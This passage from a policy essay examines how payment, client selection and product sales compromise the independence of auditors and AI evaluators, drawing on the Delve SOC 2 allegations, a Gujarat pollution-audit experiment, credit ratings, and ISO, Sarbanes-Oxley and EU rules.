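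Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied that the company issued audit reports. It said that licensed, independent auditors tested the controls and wrote the final opinions, and that customers could choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. It also said that the board minutes were templates for customers to edit, and that reports looked alike because many companies adopted the same standard controls.

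Two weeks later Delve apologised to its customers for the inconvenience and admitted that it had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, the chief executive, offered customers free repeat audits. He said the company was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and had stopped any automation that interacted with the auditors' work. He maintained that the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context, and that their author had bought Delve's product under false pretences to steal its data. The changes suggest that Delve's software and its auditors had been working too closely together, but they don't prove fraud.

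#### Why a separate auditor may not be independent

Delve said that its product and the audit verdict came from different firms, which is the separation critics of cross-selling usually ask for. But a firm that sends an auditor most of its clients can have more influence over the auditor than any of those clients. Suppose an auditor earns $2,000 per report and one software company sends it 500 clients a year. If the auditor fails one client and that client leaves, it loses $2,000. If the software company stops recommending the auditor because customers want an easier audit, the auditor loses $1 million a year. M in the honesty condition is then 500 times larger, even though the auditor sells only audits.

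A vendor of AI honesty tools could create the same problem by sending its customers to a friendly certifier. Keeping the two companies separate would help much more if the certifier got most of its work elsewhere, or if someone other than the vendor chose it.

The price that DeepDelver describes is another warning sign, if the account is accurate. Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then accepted $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which security experts try to break into a company's systems. Even if the entire fee went to the test, it would cover only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the test never took place. A startup with $32 million from investors might choose to lose money on a sale, but a customer offered this much assurance for so little should ask who will do the work.

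#### How the accusations came out

In December 2025, Delve's customers received an anonymous email about a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of audit reports. The sender said the reports were identical. Until then, each customer had normally seen only its own report, which might look reasonable. Standard controls could explain why many reports described the same procedures, but they are a weaker explanation for why auditors would use exactly the same words at every company to describe how effective a procedure was.

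The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has since told its peer reviewers, accountants who check the work of other firms, to look for this pattern. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) does not name Delve, but it warns that reviewing one SOC 2 audit is often not enough. If reviewers see signs of trouble, they may select about five audits and compare the reports, sample sizes and tests. If these are identical in ways that ignore differences between clients, the audits don't meet professional standards. Reviewers could check AI assurers in a similar way, but only if they could see full reports on several developers, including the parts those developers had asked the assurer to remove.

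Delve's customers reacted quickly. The dictation company Wispr Flow began an internal audit, found gaps between its policies and its practice, and hired a rival of Delve. Another customer hired an independent auditor, and a third said it would change providers. Reputation is supposed to discipline a firm in this way, but the customers acted only after a leak. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications were flawed, liability may rest with the companies that relied on them.

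### The four cases compared

| | Who needed the verdict to be right | Could someone re-inspect? | What else the firm sold | What an error cost it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL | Fire insurers, who paid for the damage | Yes, and UL's inspectors return to factories | Little at first; now advice and software | Insurers could stop accepting its label |
| TRUSTe | Web users, who paid it nothing | Yes, cheaply and from outside, but TRUSTe skipped promised reviews | Mainly certification in the period Edelman studied | $200,000 and closer supervision |
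| TÜV Rheinland | Patients, who could not inspect an implant | Yes, but it had no general duty to test implants or make surprise visits | Many kinds of testing and certification | Years of lawsuits, with large awards in France |
| Delve and its auditors | Companies that trusted its customers with data | Partly, by repeating the audit | Delve sold the compliance software | Lost customers; the allegations remain unproven |

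Cross-selling explains less of this than one might expect. TRUSTe was lenient when certification was nearly all it sold, and nothing in the PIP rulings suggests that TÜV missed the silicone because it hoped to sell PIP something else. Banning certifiers from selling other products to the clients they assess would probably not have prevented either failure. Delve's case is closer to the worry about companies that sell honesty tools, because Delve made money by getting its customers through an audit. But the alleged problem also included auditors who sold no software.

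UL also took money from the companies it assessed. The main difference was that insurers with their own money at risk decided whether its label was worth anything, and manufacturers could not easily ignore them. Web users and patients needed an accurate verdict just as much, but they were scattered, rarely saw the certifier's work, and had no practical way to make it stricter. Most people who rely on a verdict about an AI model are in the same position as those users and patients. An insurer that had to pay for harm caused by a deceptive model would be closer to the position of UL's founders.

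Re-inspection is valuable only when somebody has a reason to do it. TRUSTe's sites were easier to recheck than UL's wiring or PIP's implants, and an outside company automatically checked half a million sites while TRUSTe missed reviews it had promised. Outsiders could similarly check honesty certificates by testing the public versions of certified and uncertified models and comparing how often they lie. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, these outsiders would struggle to find a statistically reliable difference like the one Edelman found, but they could still catch a certified model that lied often.

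## Who pays the assurer and who chooses it

A developer can influence its assurer by paying it, by choosing it over rivals, and by deciding what it sees. Removing one of these sources of influence can leave the others in place. For example, Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI still decides whether to invite it back and what to show it.

Most of the evidence on the effects of changing who pays and chooses the assurer comes from outside AI. The best comes from an experiment with pollution audits in India.

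### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. A firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

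Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly moved about half of them to a system with four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
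- **A fixed fee.** A central pool paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- **Repeat checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

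Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineering colleges' repeat checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

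The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop, because some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at their other plants.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution itself had also fallen, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The size of the average effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11, although the researchers have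 good reasons to think those readings are genuine.

#### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, because the sample was too small to test each part separately. Most of the parts would also have been weak alone. Without checks, auditors paid a higher fee could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant. If plants had still chosen their auditors, the auditors would have weighed the risk from checks against the value of a reputation for leniency. Auditors who were assigned to plants but paid the old fee could not have afforded to take the samples.

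The honesty condition from earlier, p × L > q × (M + S), helps explain why the parts support each other. Assignment and central payment reduce q, the chance of losing the client over an unfavorable verdict. Repeat checks raise p, the chance of exposure, and a decent fee raises L by giving the auditor more to lose. The assurer in the earlier example earns $1 million from a developer, sells it no products and has a 5% chance of exposure. If assignment reduced q from 50% to 1%, the loss from exposure needed to meet the condition would fall from $10 million to $200,000.

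The evidence about individual parts of the scheme is weaker. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus made auditors more honest. Auditors working under the old system also became more accurate after an unexpected repeat check at one of their plants. But the researchers did not randomise either the bonus or these repeat checks, and they ran the scheme for only two years. Over a longer period, auditors might have learned to collude with the people checking them.

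We therefore couldn't expect an AI programme that copied only the central payment to cut false reports by 80%. The repeat checks and accuracy pay would be the hardest parts to copy. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two honest assessors could easily disagree about how often a model lies because they used different scenarios. Paying them to agree might only lead them to use the same test. Assigning assessors to developers seems easier. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, which would suit assessors who work inside a developer.

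### What happened when Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

Credit rating agencies made the opposite change. Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

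When only Moody's charged bond issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. Once S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. In a summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category. That lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

The conflict of interest is a more likely explanation for the rise than a correction of earlier strictness. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, and an agency correcting a general habit of strictness would have had no obvious reason to be so selective. The rise alone does not prove that the new ratings were too generous, because S&P might have been too strict when investors paid, and its new ratings only matched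 those of another agency that charged issuers.

S&P's switch to charging issuers also gave them some power over selection, because an issuer that pays can threaten to stop. The study is often described as a test of who pays, but we can't tell from its data whether payment or selection mattered more.

### Ways to pay for AI assurance

Philanthropy and payments from developers fund most AI assessment organisations today, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). An appendix lists alternatives, including industry levies, pools run by regulators, and payments from customers or insurers. The main options differ in who would have the power to replace a strict assurer.

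| Who funds it | Who would choose the assurer | Who gains from a lenient verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer, and an assurer hoping for more work |
| Developers, through a pooled fund | The fund's managers | All the contributing developers |
| Developers, through a levy with assigned assessors | A public clearinghouse | The developer, but the assessor gains little |
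| Customers | The customers, unless they leave it to the developer | Customers already committed to the model |
| Philanthropic donors | Donors and evaluators, though the developer controls inside access | Donors with money in AI companies |
| The state | A public agency | A government that wants its AI industry to succeed |

**Developer-pays** is the easiest model to arrange, and it suits a developer that mainly wants to find its own mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes developers engaging assessors at whatever times and depths are most likely to produce useful results. That is sensible for internal learning, but it lets the developer decide when and how thoroughly it is assessed. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can turn into "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess.

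Paying an assurer in advance removes one incentive to report favourably. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required upfront payment, so an agency would earn something even if the issuer disliked the rating. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has more than 100 signatories and similarly rules out any payment that depends on the findings. A developer could still reward a favourable report by hiring the same assurer for its next model.

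**A pooled fund** makes that harder. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that each leading AI company pay in about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit, though a company that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period.

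Koivula and Tlaie take their inspiration from the first TÜV, which more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865. Its members pooled their money for inspections, but they also insured the boilers, so they shared the cost of a bad inspection. Developers in an AI fund would share only the cost of inspections. They would all benefit if the fund's standards were low, although they would also suffer if a scandal made customers distrust AI in general.

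The fund would also have to survive losing a major contributor. If one developer provided a third of the money and could leave at any time, its complaints about a strict assessor would be hard to ignore. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to help start the fund, which would raise money quickly but give the industry a large role in designing it.

**A levy with assigned assessors** is closest to the Gujarat design. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, fund them through an industry fee and match them with developers. The proposal's main weakness is that the fee would be opt-in. Gujarat could close a factory that filed no audit, and about three in ten plants still didn't file one. A developer that expected a bad verdict would risk much less by staying out of a voluntary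 scheme, unless customers or regulators treated its absence as a warning.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* supports a more competitive version, in which the government sets safety standards and licenses a market of private verifiers. AI companies that opted in would gain legal clarity. If they could also choose their verifier, the scheme would resemble New York's emissions tests, where licensed garages became more lenient when they had rivals nearby. Licensing would limit companies to approved verifiers, but they could still look for the most lenient one.

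**Payment by customers** would mean that the people paying the assurer want to know whether the model works. Fortune (2026) reports Miles Brundage's view that large businesses buying AI models may demand audits, as may insurers. But they may not pay for the audits they demand. Companies that demanded SOC 2 reports from Delve's customers left those customers to hire the auditor. A hospital that commissioned its own assessment would bear the whole cost, while every other hospital could benefit from the published result. Customers would probably need to buy assessments jointly, and they would still need the developer's permission to see anything beyond the public model.

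Customers may not always want the truth either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises a study in which the financial position of a paying investor biased participants' ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, but paying customers could easily bias AI assurance in the same way. A bank that has already built its customer service around a model might prefer a clean report to show its regulator.

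**The state** can pay for assessments without relying on developers for business. By January 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, far more people than METR or Apollo. But a government may want a lenient verdict on a company it regards as a national champion, or a harsh one on a company it dislikes. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made American federal agencies less independent, and partly for that reason wants private auditors to do the work. The clearinghouse that would accredit and assign those auditors would still be federal, so political pressure could affect its choices.

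Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they recommend no single model because little evidence shows how the alternatives perform. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for evaluators whose income would depend on the model adopted. Their caution seems right, though the Gujarat experiment gives some guidance. Changing who pays is unlikely to help much if the developer can still replace the assessor.

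### Limits on income from one client

If developers pay the assurer, a simpler safeguard is to limit how much it earns from any one of them. The international code of ethics for accountants requires an audit firm to consider an outside review of its work when a listed client provides more than 15% of its fees for two years in a row. Britain's stricter ethical standard bars a firm from auditing a listed company that regularly provides more than 10% of its fees, and sets the limit at 15% for most unlisted companies.

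FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does research and tests AI models, has a stricter rule. According to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, it caps combined revenue from all for-profit AI developers and charities acting for them at 10% of its annual total. It charges developers market rates where practical, to avoid subsidising them with donors' money, and promises to disclose what share of its revenue they provide.

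These limits have very different effects in a market with few clients. Suppose an assurer earns $1 million a year from each of four leading developers.

| Limit | Total income it would need | Income needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 15% from any one client | $6.7m | $2.7m |
| 10% from any one client | $10m | $6m |
| 10% from all developers together | $40m | $36m |

There are so few leading AI developers that an assurer can't meet these limits just by taking on more of them as clients. The limits are even harder for a new assurer to meet, because its first client provides all of its fees. If a regulator immediately applied the accountants' limits to AI, it might protect the largest existing firms from competition without making them more honest.

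The assurer could make up the difference by selling products to companies it does not assess. FAR.AI instead relies mainly on donations. Under its cap, each extra dollar from developers requires another nine from elsewhere, so it can do more paid testing only if its donors give much more. The cap works well for a research organisation that tests models on the side, but it would be hard to build an assurance industry this way.

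Even with a fee cap like FAR.AI's, an evaluator that gets more than 90% of its money from elsewhere can have to accept a developer's terms to see a model. FAR.AI has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish insights from its work, but it signs non-disclosure agreements that often prevent it from commenting publicly on its tests of unreleased models.

### Access as payment in kind

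Early access to a model is valuable to an evaluator even when the developer pays it nothing. The evaluator can publish findings that nobody else can, which attracts donors, staff and attention. Suppose donors give an evaluator an extra $1 million a year because it can report on one developer's unreleased models. Losing that access would cost it as much as losing a client that pays $1 million a year, and a ban on fees would not change that.

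METR, for example, says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it does use "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. Its head, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Barnes explained that developers gave METR free model access for evaluations, and that several also gave it continuing access for other research.

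Free access is in some ways a worse form of dependence than a grant. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but count credits from an AI provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. Across 12 African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises, they found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access were at most partly independent.

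That result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to test a model without risking access to it, but their examples are still useful. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute designed tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. Its staff were credited as co-authors of the report, so a reader might have assumed that Kenya could have checked the results itself.

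A developer can pressure a critical assessor by reducing its access without cutting it off entirely. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days, and that some struggle with very low limits on how many questions they can send. If an assessor published a harsh report and then got three days instead of three weeks with the next model, outsiders would have trouble telling whether the developer was punishing it or rushing the launch, and the assessor might not be sure either.

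Developers can also offer evaluators jobs. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman points out that one evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job at the time. A ban on fees would not have covered those talks either.

The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks developers to give embedded evaluators the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, protection from retaliation, and funding they can count on after an unflattering report. Some of the signatories run organisations that would receive this access and money, but the terms would also help relying parties. The letter only makes requests, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further by requiring companies that sign it to undergo outside evaluation, at least when they can find a qualified assessor. Even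 then, the developer may be able to choose its assessor.

### The objection to philanthropic funding

Evaluators often present donations as an alternative to being paid by the developers they evaluate. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that donations only make evaluators' ties to AI companies less direct. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust an environmental evaluator with similar links to BP and Shell.

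A reasonable test, from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, is whether an outsider who saw a full account of the staff's potential conflicts would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman thinks many people would say yes if they applied the same test to donors. Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

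A donor who owns shares in a developer could lose more from a damaging report than they gave the evaluator. With $1 billion of shares, they would lose $10 million if the report reduced the share price by 1%. The donor wouldn't need to ask for a more favorable report, because an evaluator that knew about the shares might already worry about its next grant.

Evaluators answer that they have many donors and refuse money that poses the most obvious conflicts of interest. METR says it relies on "a wide range of independent donors" and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Under the looser policy in Barnes's earlier post, METR would consider gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. METR has presumably tightened the rule since. METR's *Why donate?* adds that independent funding helps keep its research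 accurate.

Brundage sees employees' money differently. His institute, AVERI, campaigns for independent audits of AI companies and raised $7.5 million partly from people who work at them. According to The Decoder, he says these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, since an employee who wanted lenient audits would have little reason to fund a campaign for stricter ones. But many employees own shares in their companies, and an evaluator can't easily tell how a donor would react to a report that threatened the value of those shares.

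Having many donors helps less if one of them provides most of the money. The *Funders* page of Epoch AI, a research group, lists two grants from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder: $8.5 million in 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. An accountant would worry about relying so heavily on one client. Donors may also share an outlook, not just investments. Those who fund evaluators because they fear AI might welcome an alarming result more than a reassuring one, so philanthropic money could bias a verdict in either direction.

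Bak-Coleman identifies ties that could cause bias, but does not show that any donor changed a finding. The comparison with oil or tobacco companies is somewhat unfair to evaluators whose donors only own AI shares, because a company that funds its own critics has a more direct interest in what they say than a shareholder does. Still, an evaluator that asks the public to trust it because it takes no money from developers should be willing to disclose how much its largest donors have invested in those developers.

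## Rules that separate assurance from product sales

A rule requiring disclosure of donors' shareholdings would be mild compared with the rules for auditors and certifiers, who have mixed assurance with sales for much longer. Those rules include outright bans on selling some services.

To compare the rules, suppose a vendor sells an AI developer a live monitor that reads the records of the developer's agents and flags likely lies. The vendor's engineers install it and sometimes suggest changes to the model's training. The developer then asks the vendor to certify that the developer's newest model reports honestly on its work. The sums and odds are the same as in the earlier example. The assessments are worth $1 million to the vendor and the product sales $4 million, so lying would be unprofitable only if exposure cost the vendor more than $50 million.

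### From disclosure to a complete ban

The weakest rule requires the vendor to tell readers about its sales. Transluce, which evaluates models and makes the transcript tool Docent, has such a rule. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* lets it take developers' money for evaluations or products, but requires it to publish the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their employees. In 2025, OpenAI employees provided 6% and Anthropic employees 32%, all as unrestricted donations. The companies provided nothing, and by November 2026 Transluce had done no paid evaluations.

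Disclosure does not remove any of the five threats to independence. A hospital that learns about the $4 million has a reason to trust the vendor's verdict less, but it can't tell how much less.

Disclosing a developer's power over a report has the same limit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in another METR publication, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing and METR changed no conclusions. These disclosures are unusually candid and help readers, but readers of the first report still can't check whether the missing evidence supports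 METR's conclusions.

#### Separate teams

The vendor could also keep its assessors apart from the people who sell and install the monitor. ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, shows how far this can go. Its 2012 edition defines three types of body:

- Type A is independent. It can't belong to an organisation that designs, makes, supplies, installs, buys, owns, uses or maintains the items it inspects.
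- Type B is a separate unit that inspects only for its own parent organisation, much as a developer's in-house safety testers do.
- Type C may belong to an organisation that makes or supplies the items, and may inspect for outsiders. The same person can't normally supply an item and inspect it.

Separate teams reduce self-review, because engineers no longer grade their own work. They do little to reduce self-interest, because the assessors' employer would still lose $5 million of business if the client left. India's rating agencies had firewalls, and even separate subsidiaries, yet they gave slightly higher ratings to companies that bought their consulting.

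Relying parties can also use the types to identify what kind of inspector they are dealing with. A hospital that understood the types would learn more from "Type C" on an AI honesty report than from the word "independent".

#### Separate companies

Moving the assessors into their own company helps much more if the new company also has different owners. If the vendor's shareholders own both companies, they still risk all $5 million on a bad verdict, and the loss needed to make honesty pay remains $50 million. With unrelated owners, the certifier risks only its $1 million of assessment work, and the required loss falls to $10 million.

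ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, allows a company related to the certifier to sell the certified product or advise on it. In that case, the certifier's managers and the people who review evidence and decide on certificates must not take part in the related company's business, and that company's staff must not take part in their work. These rules are stricter than just having separate teams, but the owners still have an interest in both businesses.

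Even when a vendor and a certifier have unrelated owners, the vendor can control the certifier by sending it customers, as Delve allegedly could with its auditors. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, partly addresses this by listing commissions and other inducements for referring clients among the possible threats to a certifier's impartiality.

#### A waiting period

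Under the same standard, if a company related to the certifier has advised a client on its management system, the certifier can reduce the threat to its impartiality by waiting two years after the advice ended before certifying that system. The standard suggests the same gap before an individual who advised a client helps audit that client.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. The auditor also can't charge a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

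A gap between a vendor's advice and its assessment mainly reduces self-review. Anthropic has recently released a new Fable model about every 11 weeks, and a developer releasing at that rate would produce about nine versions in two years. The ninth might reflect little of the vendor's advice, although training data and methods can last much longer than any one model.

A waiting period after the assurance work reduces a vendor's self-interest only modestly, because the vendor can still sell later. Suppose the $4 million represents equal yearly profits that continue indefinitely, and the vendor discounts future money at 10% a year. A two-year wait before selling would reduce the value of those sales to about $3.3 million, and the loss needed to keep the vendor honest from $50 million to $43 million. The European rule's 12-month wait is stricter in practice than it appears, because a firm that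 audits the same platform every year never reaches the end of it.

#### A ban for the same client

Section 201 of America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, forbids the auditor of a listed company to sell that company certain other services at the same time. The section names eight kinds, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuation and outsourced internal audit. The auditor may sell most other services, such as tax advice, only if a committee of the client's board approves them in advance. The auditor may sell any of the eight to companies it doesn't audit.

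The list suggests that Congress worried about auditors reviewing their own work as much as about money. An auditor who designs a client's accounting system will later have to rely on the numbers it produces. The SEC's rules relax several of the bans when the auditor can reasonably conclude that it will not have to audit the results. But the evidence for the ban on designing financial systems is weak, since Kinney and his co-authors found no clear link between fees for that work and later corrections to the accounts.

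For the imagined vendor, a similar ban would reduce the loss needed to keep it honest from $50 million to $10 million. The vendor could still profit from its verdicts in other ways. It would want the developer to keep hiring it for assessments. If the developer used its own monitor, the vendor could also gain by finding fault with that monitor, since other companies might then buy the vendor's monitor instead.

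#### A ban for the whole firm

ISO/IEC 17021-1 is stricter about advice on management systems. A certifier and any company it controls can't offer this advice to anyone, including companies the certifier will never certify.

Article 31 of the EU's AI Act sets broader rules for the notified bodies that check some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric ones. A notified body, its top managers and its assessors can't be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also can't do work, particularly consultancy, that might conflict with their independent judgement. The body must be independent of the company it assesses, anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and the company's competitors.

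A whole-firm ban removes the vendor's interest in the market for monitors, but the vendor still wants to be hired again, as the Swedish vehicle inspections showed.

The strictest rule also takes away income that could help keep the vendor honest. In the earlier comparison, only the firm that sold products to hospitals and banks had enough to lose from a scandal. So if an assurer's other customers care about honest verdicts, the strictest rule can leave it with a weaker reason to be honest than a rule that only bans selling products to the clients it assesses.

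### Which rules would stop the vendor

Much depends on whether selling the monitor counts as consultancy. ISO/IEC 17021-1 defines consultancy as helping to establish, implement or maintain a management system. Selling ready-made software probably doesn't qualify. But the imagined vendor's engineers also install the monitor, which is presumably one of the controls the developer relies on to manage its AI systems. If they adapt it to the developer's policies as well, they are very likely helping to implement the management system.

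ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, on top of those in ISO/IEC 17021-1, so the ban on consultancy applies to them too. The vendor therefore couldn't certify that the developer meets ISO/IEC 42001. However, that certificate covers how the developer manages AI, and the developer wants its model certified as honest.

ISO/IEC 17065 would be a closer fit for a certificate for the model. That standard bars a certifier from designing, making, installing, distributing or maintaining the product it certifies, and from providing consultancy to its clients, which includes taking part in the product's design. The vendor didn't build the model, but suggesting changes to its training looks much like taking part in its design. If the vendor had only sold the software, the standard would not clearly forbid the certificate, but the vendor would have to identify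 the threat to its impartiality and show how it had dealt with it. But if the developer shipped the monitor as part of the certified product, the vendor would be certifying something it had partly designed.

| Rule | If the vendor installs the monitor and advises on training | If it only sells the software |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 | Forbids it to certify the AI management system | Probably allows it, with safeguards |
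| ISO/IEC 17065 | Forbids it to certify the model | Allows it with safeguards, unless the monitor is part of the certified product |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Rules out Type A; Type C may be possible | May allow Type A, if the monitor is not among the items inspected |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 201 | Does not reach it; bans similar work by financial auditors | Does not reach it |
| Digital Services Act, article 37 | Reaches it only if it audits a very large platform; then forbids related sales for 12 months before and after | The same |
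| AI Act, article 31 | Reaches it only if it is a notified body; then forbids the advice | Reaches it only if it is a notified body; then probably forbids sales to the developer it assesses |

None of the three laws covers a private certificate that a general-purpose language model is honest. The ISO standards would cover it only if the vendor sought accreditation, or if a customer or regulator insisted on it. Otherwise, the vendor could publish its certificate without following any of the rules in the table.

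Legislators have begun to close this gap, though mostly for catastrophic risks and not for honesty. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the new American laws. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have their catastrophic risk assessments audited each year by outsiders who are "competent" and "financially independent" of such companies. A vendor with $4 million of sales to the developer would struggle to meet the second condition on any ordinary reading. A California law passed in September 2026 lets verifiers earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but it doesn't require developers to use them.

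Kalkar and colleagues want a clearer rule, modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley, that would bar evaluators from selling advice, or help with fixing the problems they find, to the companies they evaluate. This would stop the imagined vendor from suggesting changes to training. It might not cover a vendor that sold only software, and selling software may be the more profitable business.

The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, is considering scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence instead of imposing a simple ban. It discussed the proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A score could reflect whether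 a vendor earns 2% or 60% of its income from the developer, which a yes-or-no rule can't do. But a high rating for skill could also offset a serious conflict of interest, unless the Office sets a separate minimum for independence.

### What AEF-1 requires

AI evaluators have also written a rule for themselves, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on December 4, 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. METR, RAND and SecureBio were among the other founding members, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

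AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, and evaluators can complete a checklist to show whether they met its conditions.

- Control: the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Payment: a fee doesn't by itself break the rule on control. Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, and that policy allows paid evaluations and product sales with disclosure.
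- Publication: the evaluator should decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, AEF-1 also calls for enough access, computing power and time to do the work properly.
- Conflicts of interest: the evaluator must publish and follow a policy on conflicts, and disclose any that are relevant to the evaluation. According to Kalkar and colleagues, people who directly own shares in the assessed company, or whose immediate family do, should not take part.

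The imagined vendor could probably meet these conditions by disclosing its sales. The main exception would be if the vendor got so much of its income from the developer that the developer effectively controlled it. AEF-1's rules on product sales are therefore among the weaker ones, although its rules on employees' shares are stricter.

The AI Evaluator Forum goes further in its September 2026 open letter on embedded evaluators, saying that an embedded evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer. For most young firms $4 million would be significant, so the vendor would not qualify. But the letter doesn't define "significant", and it isn't binding. Transluce's chief executive signed it in a personal capacity, and Transluce's own policy allows sales to developers, which is compatible with the letter only if those sales stay small.

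Developers are setting similar tests. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This is a sensible standard, but Anthropic decides which evaluators meet it.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

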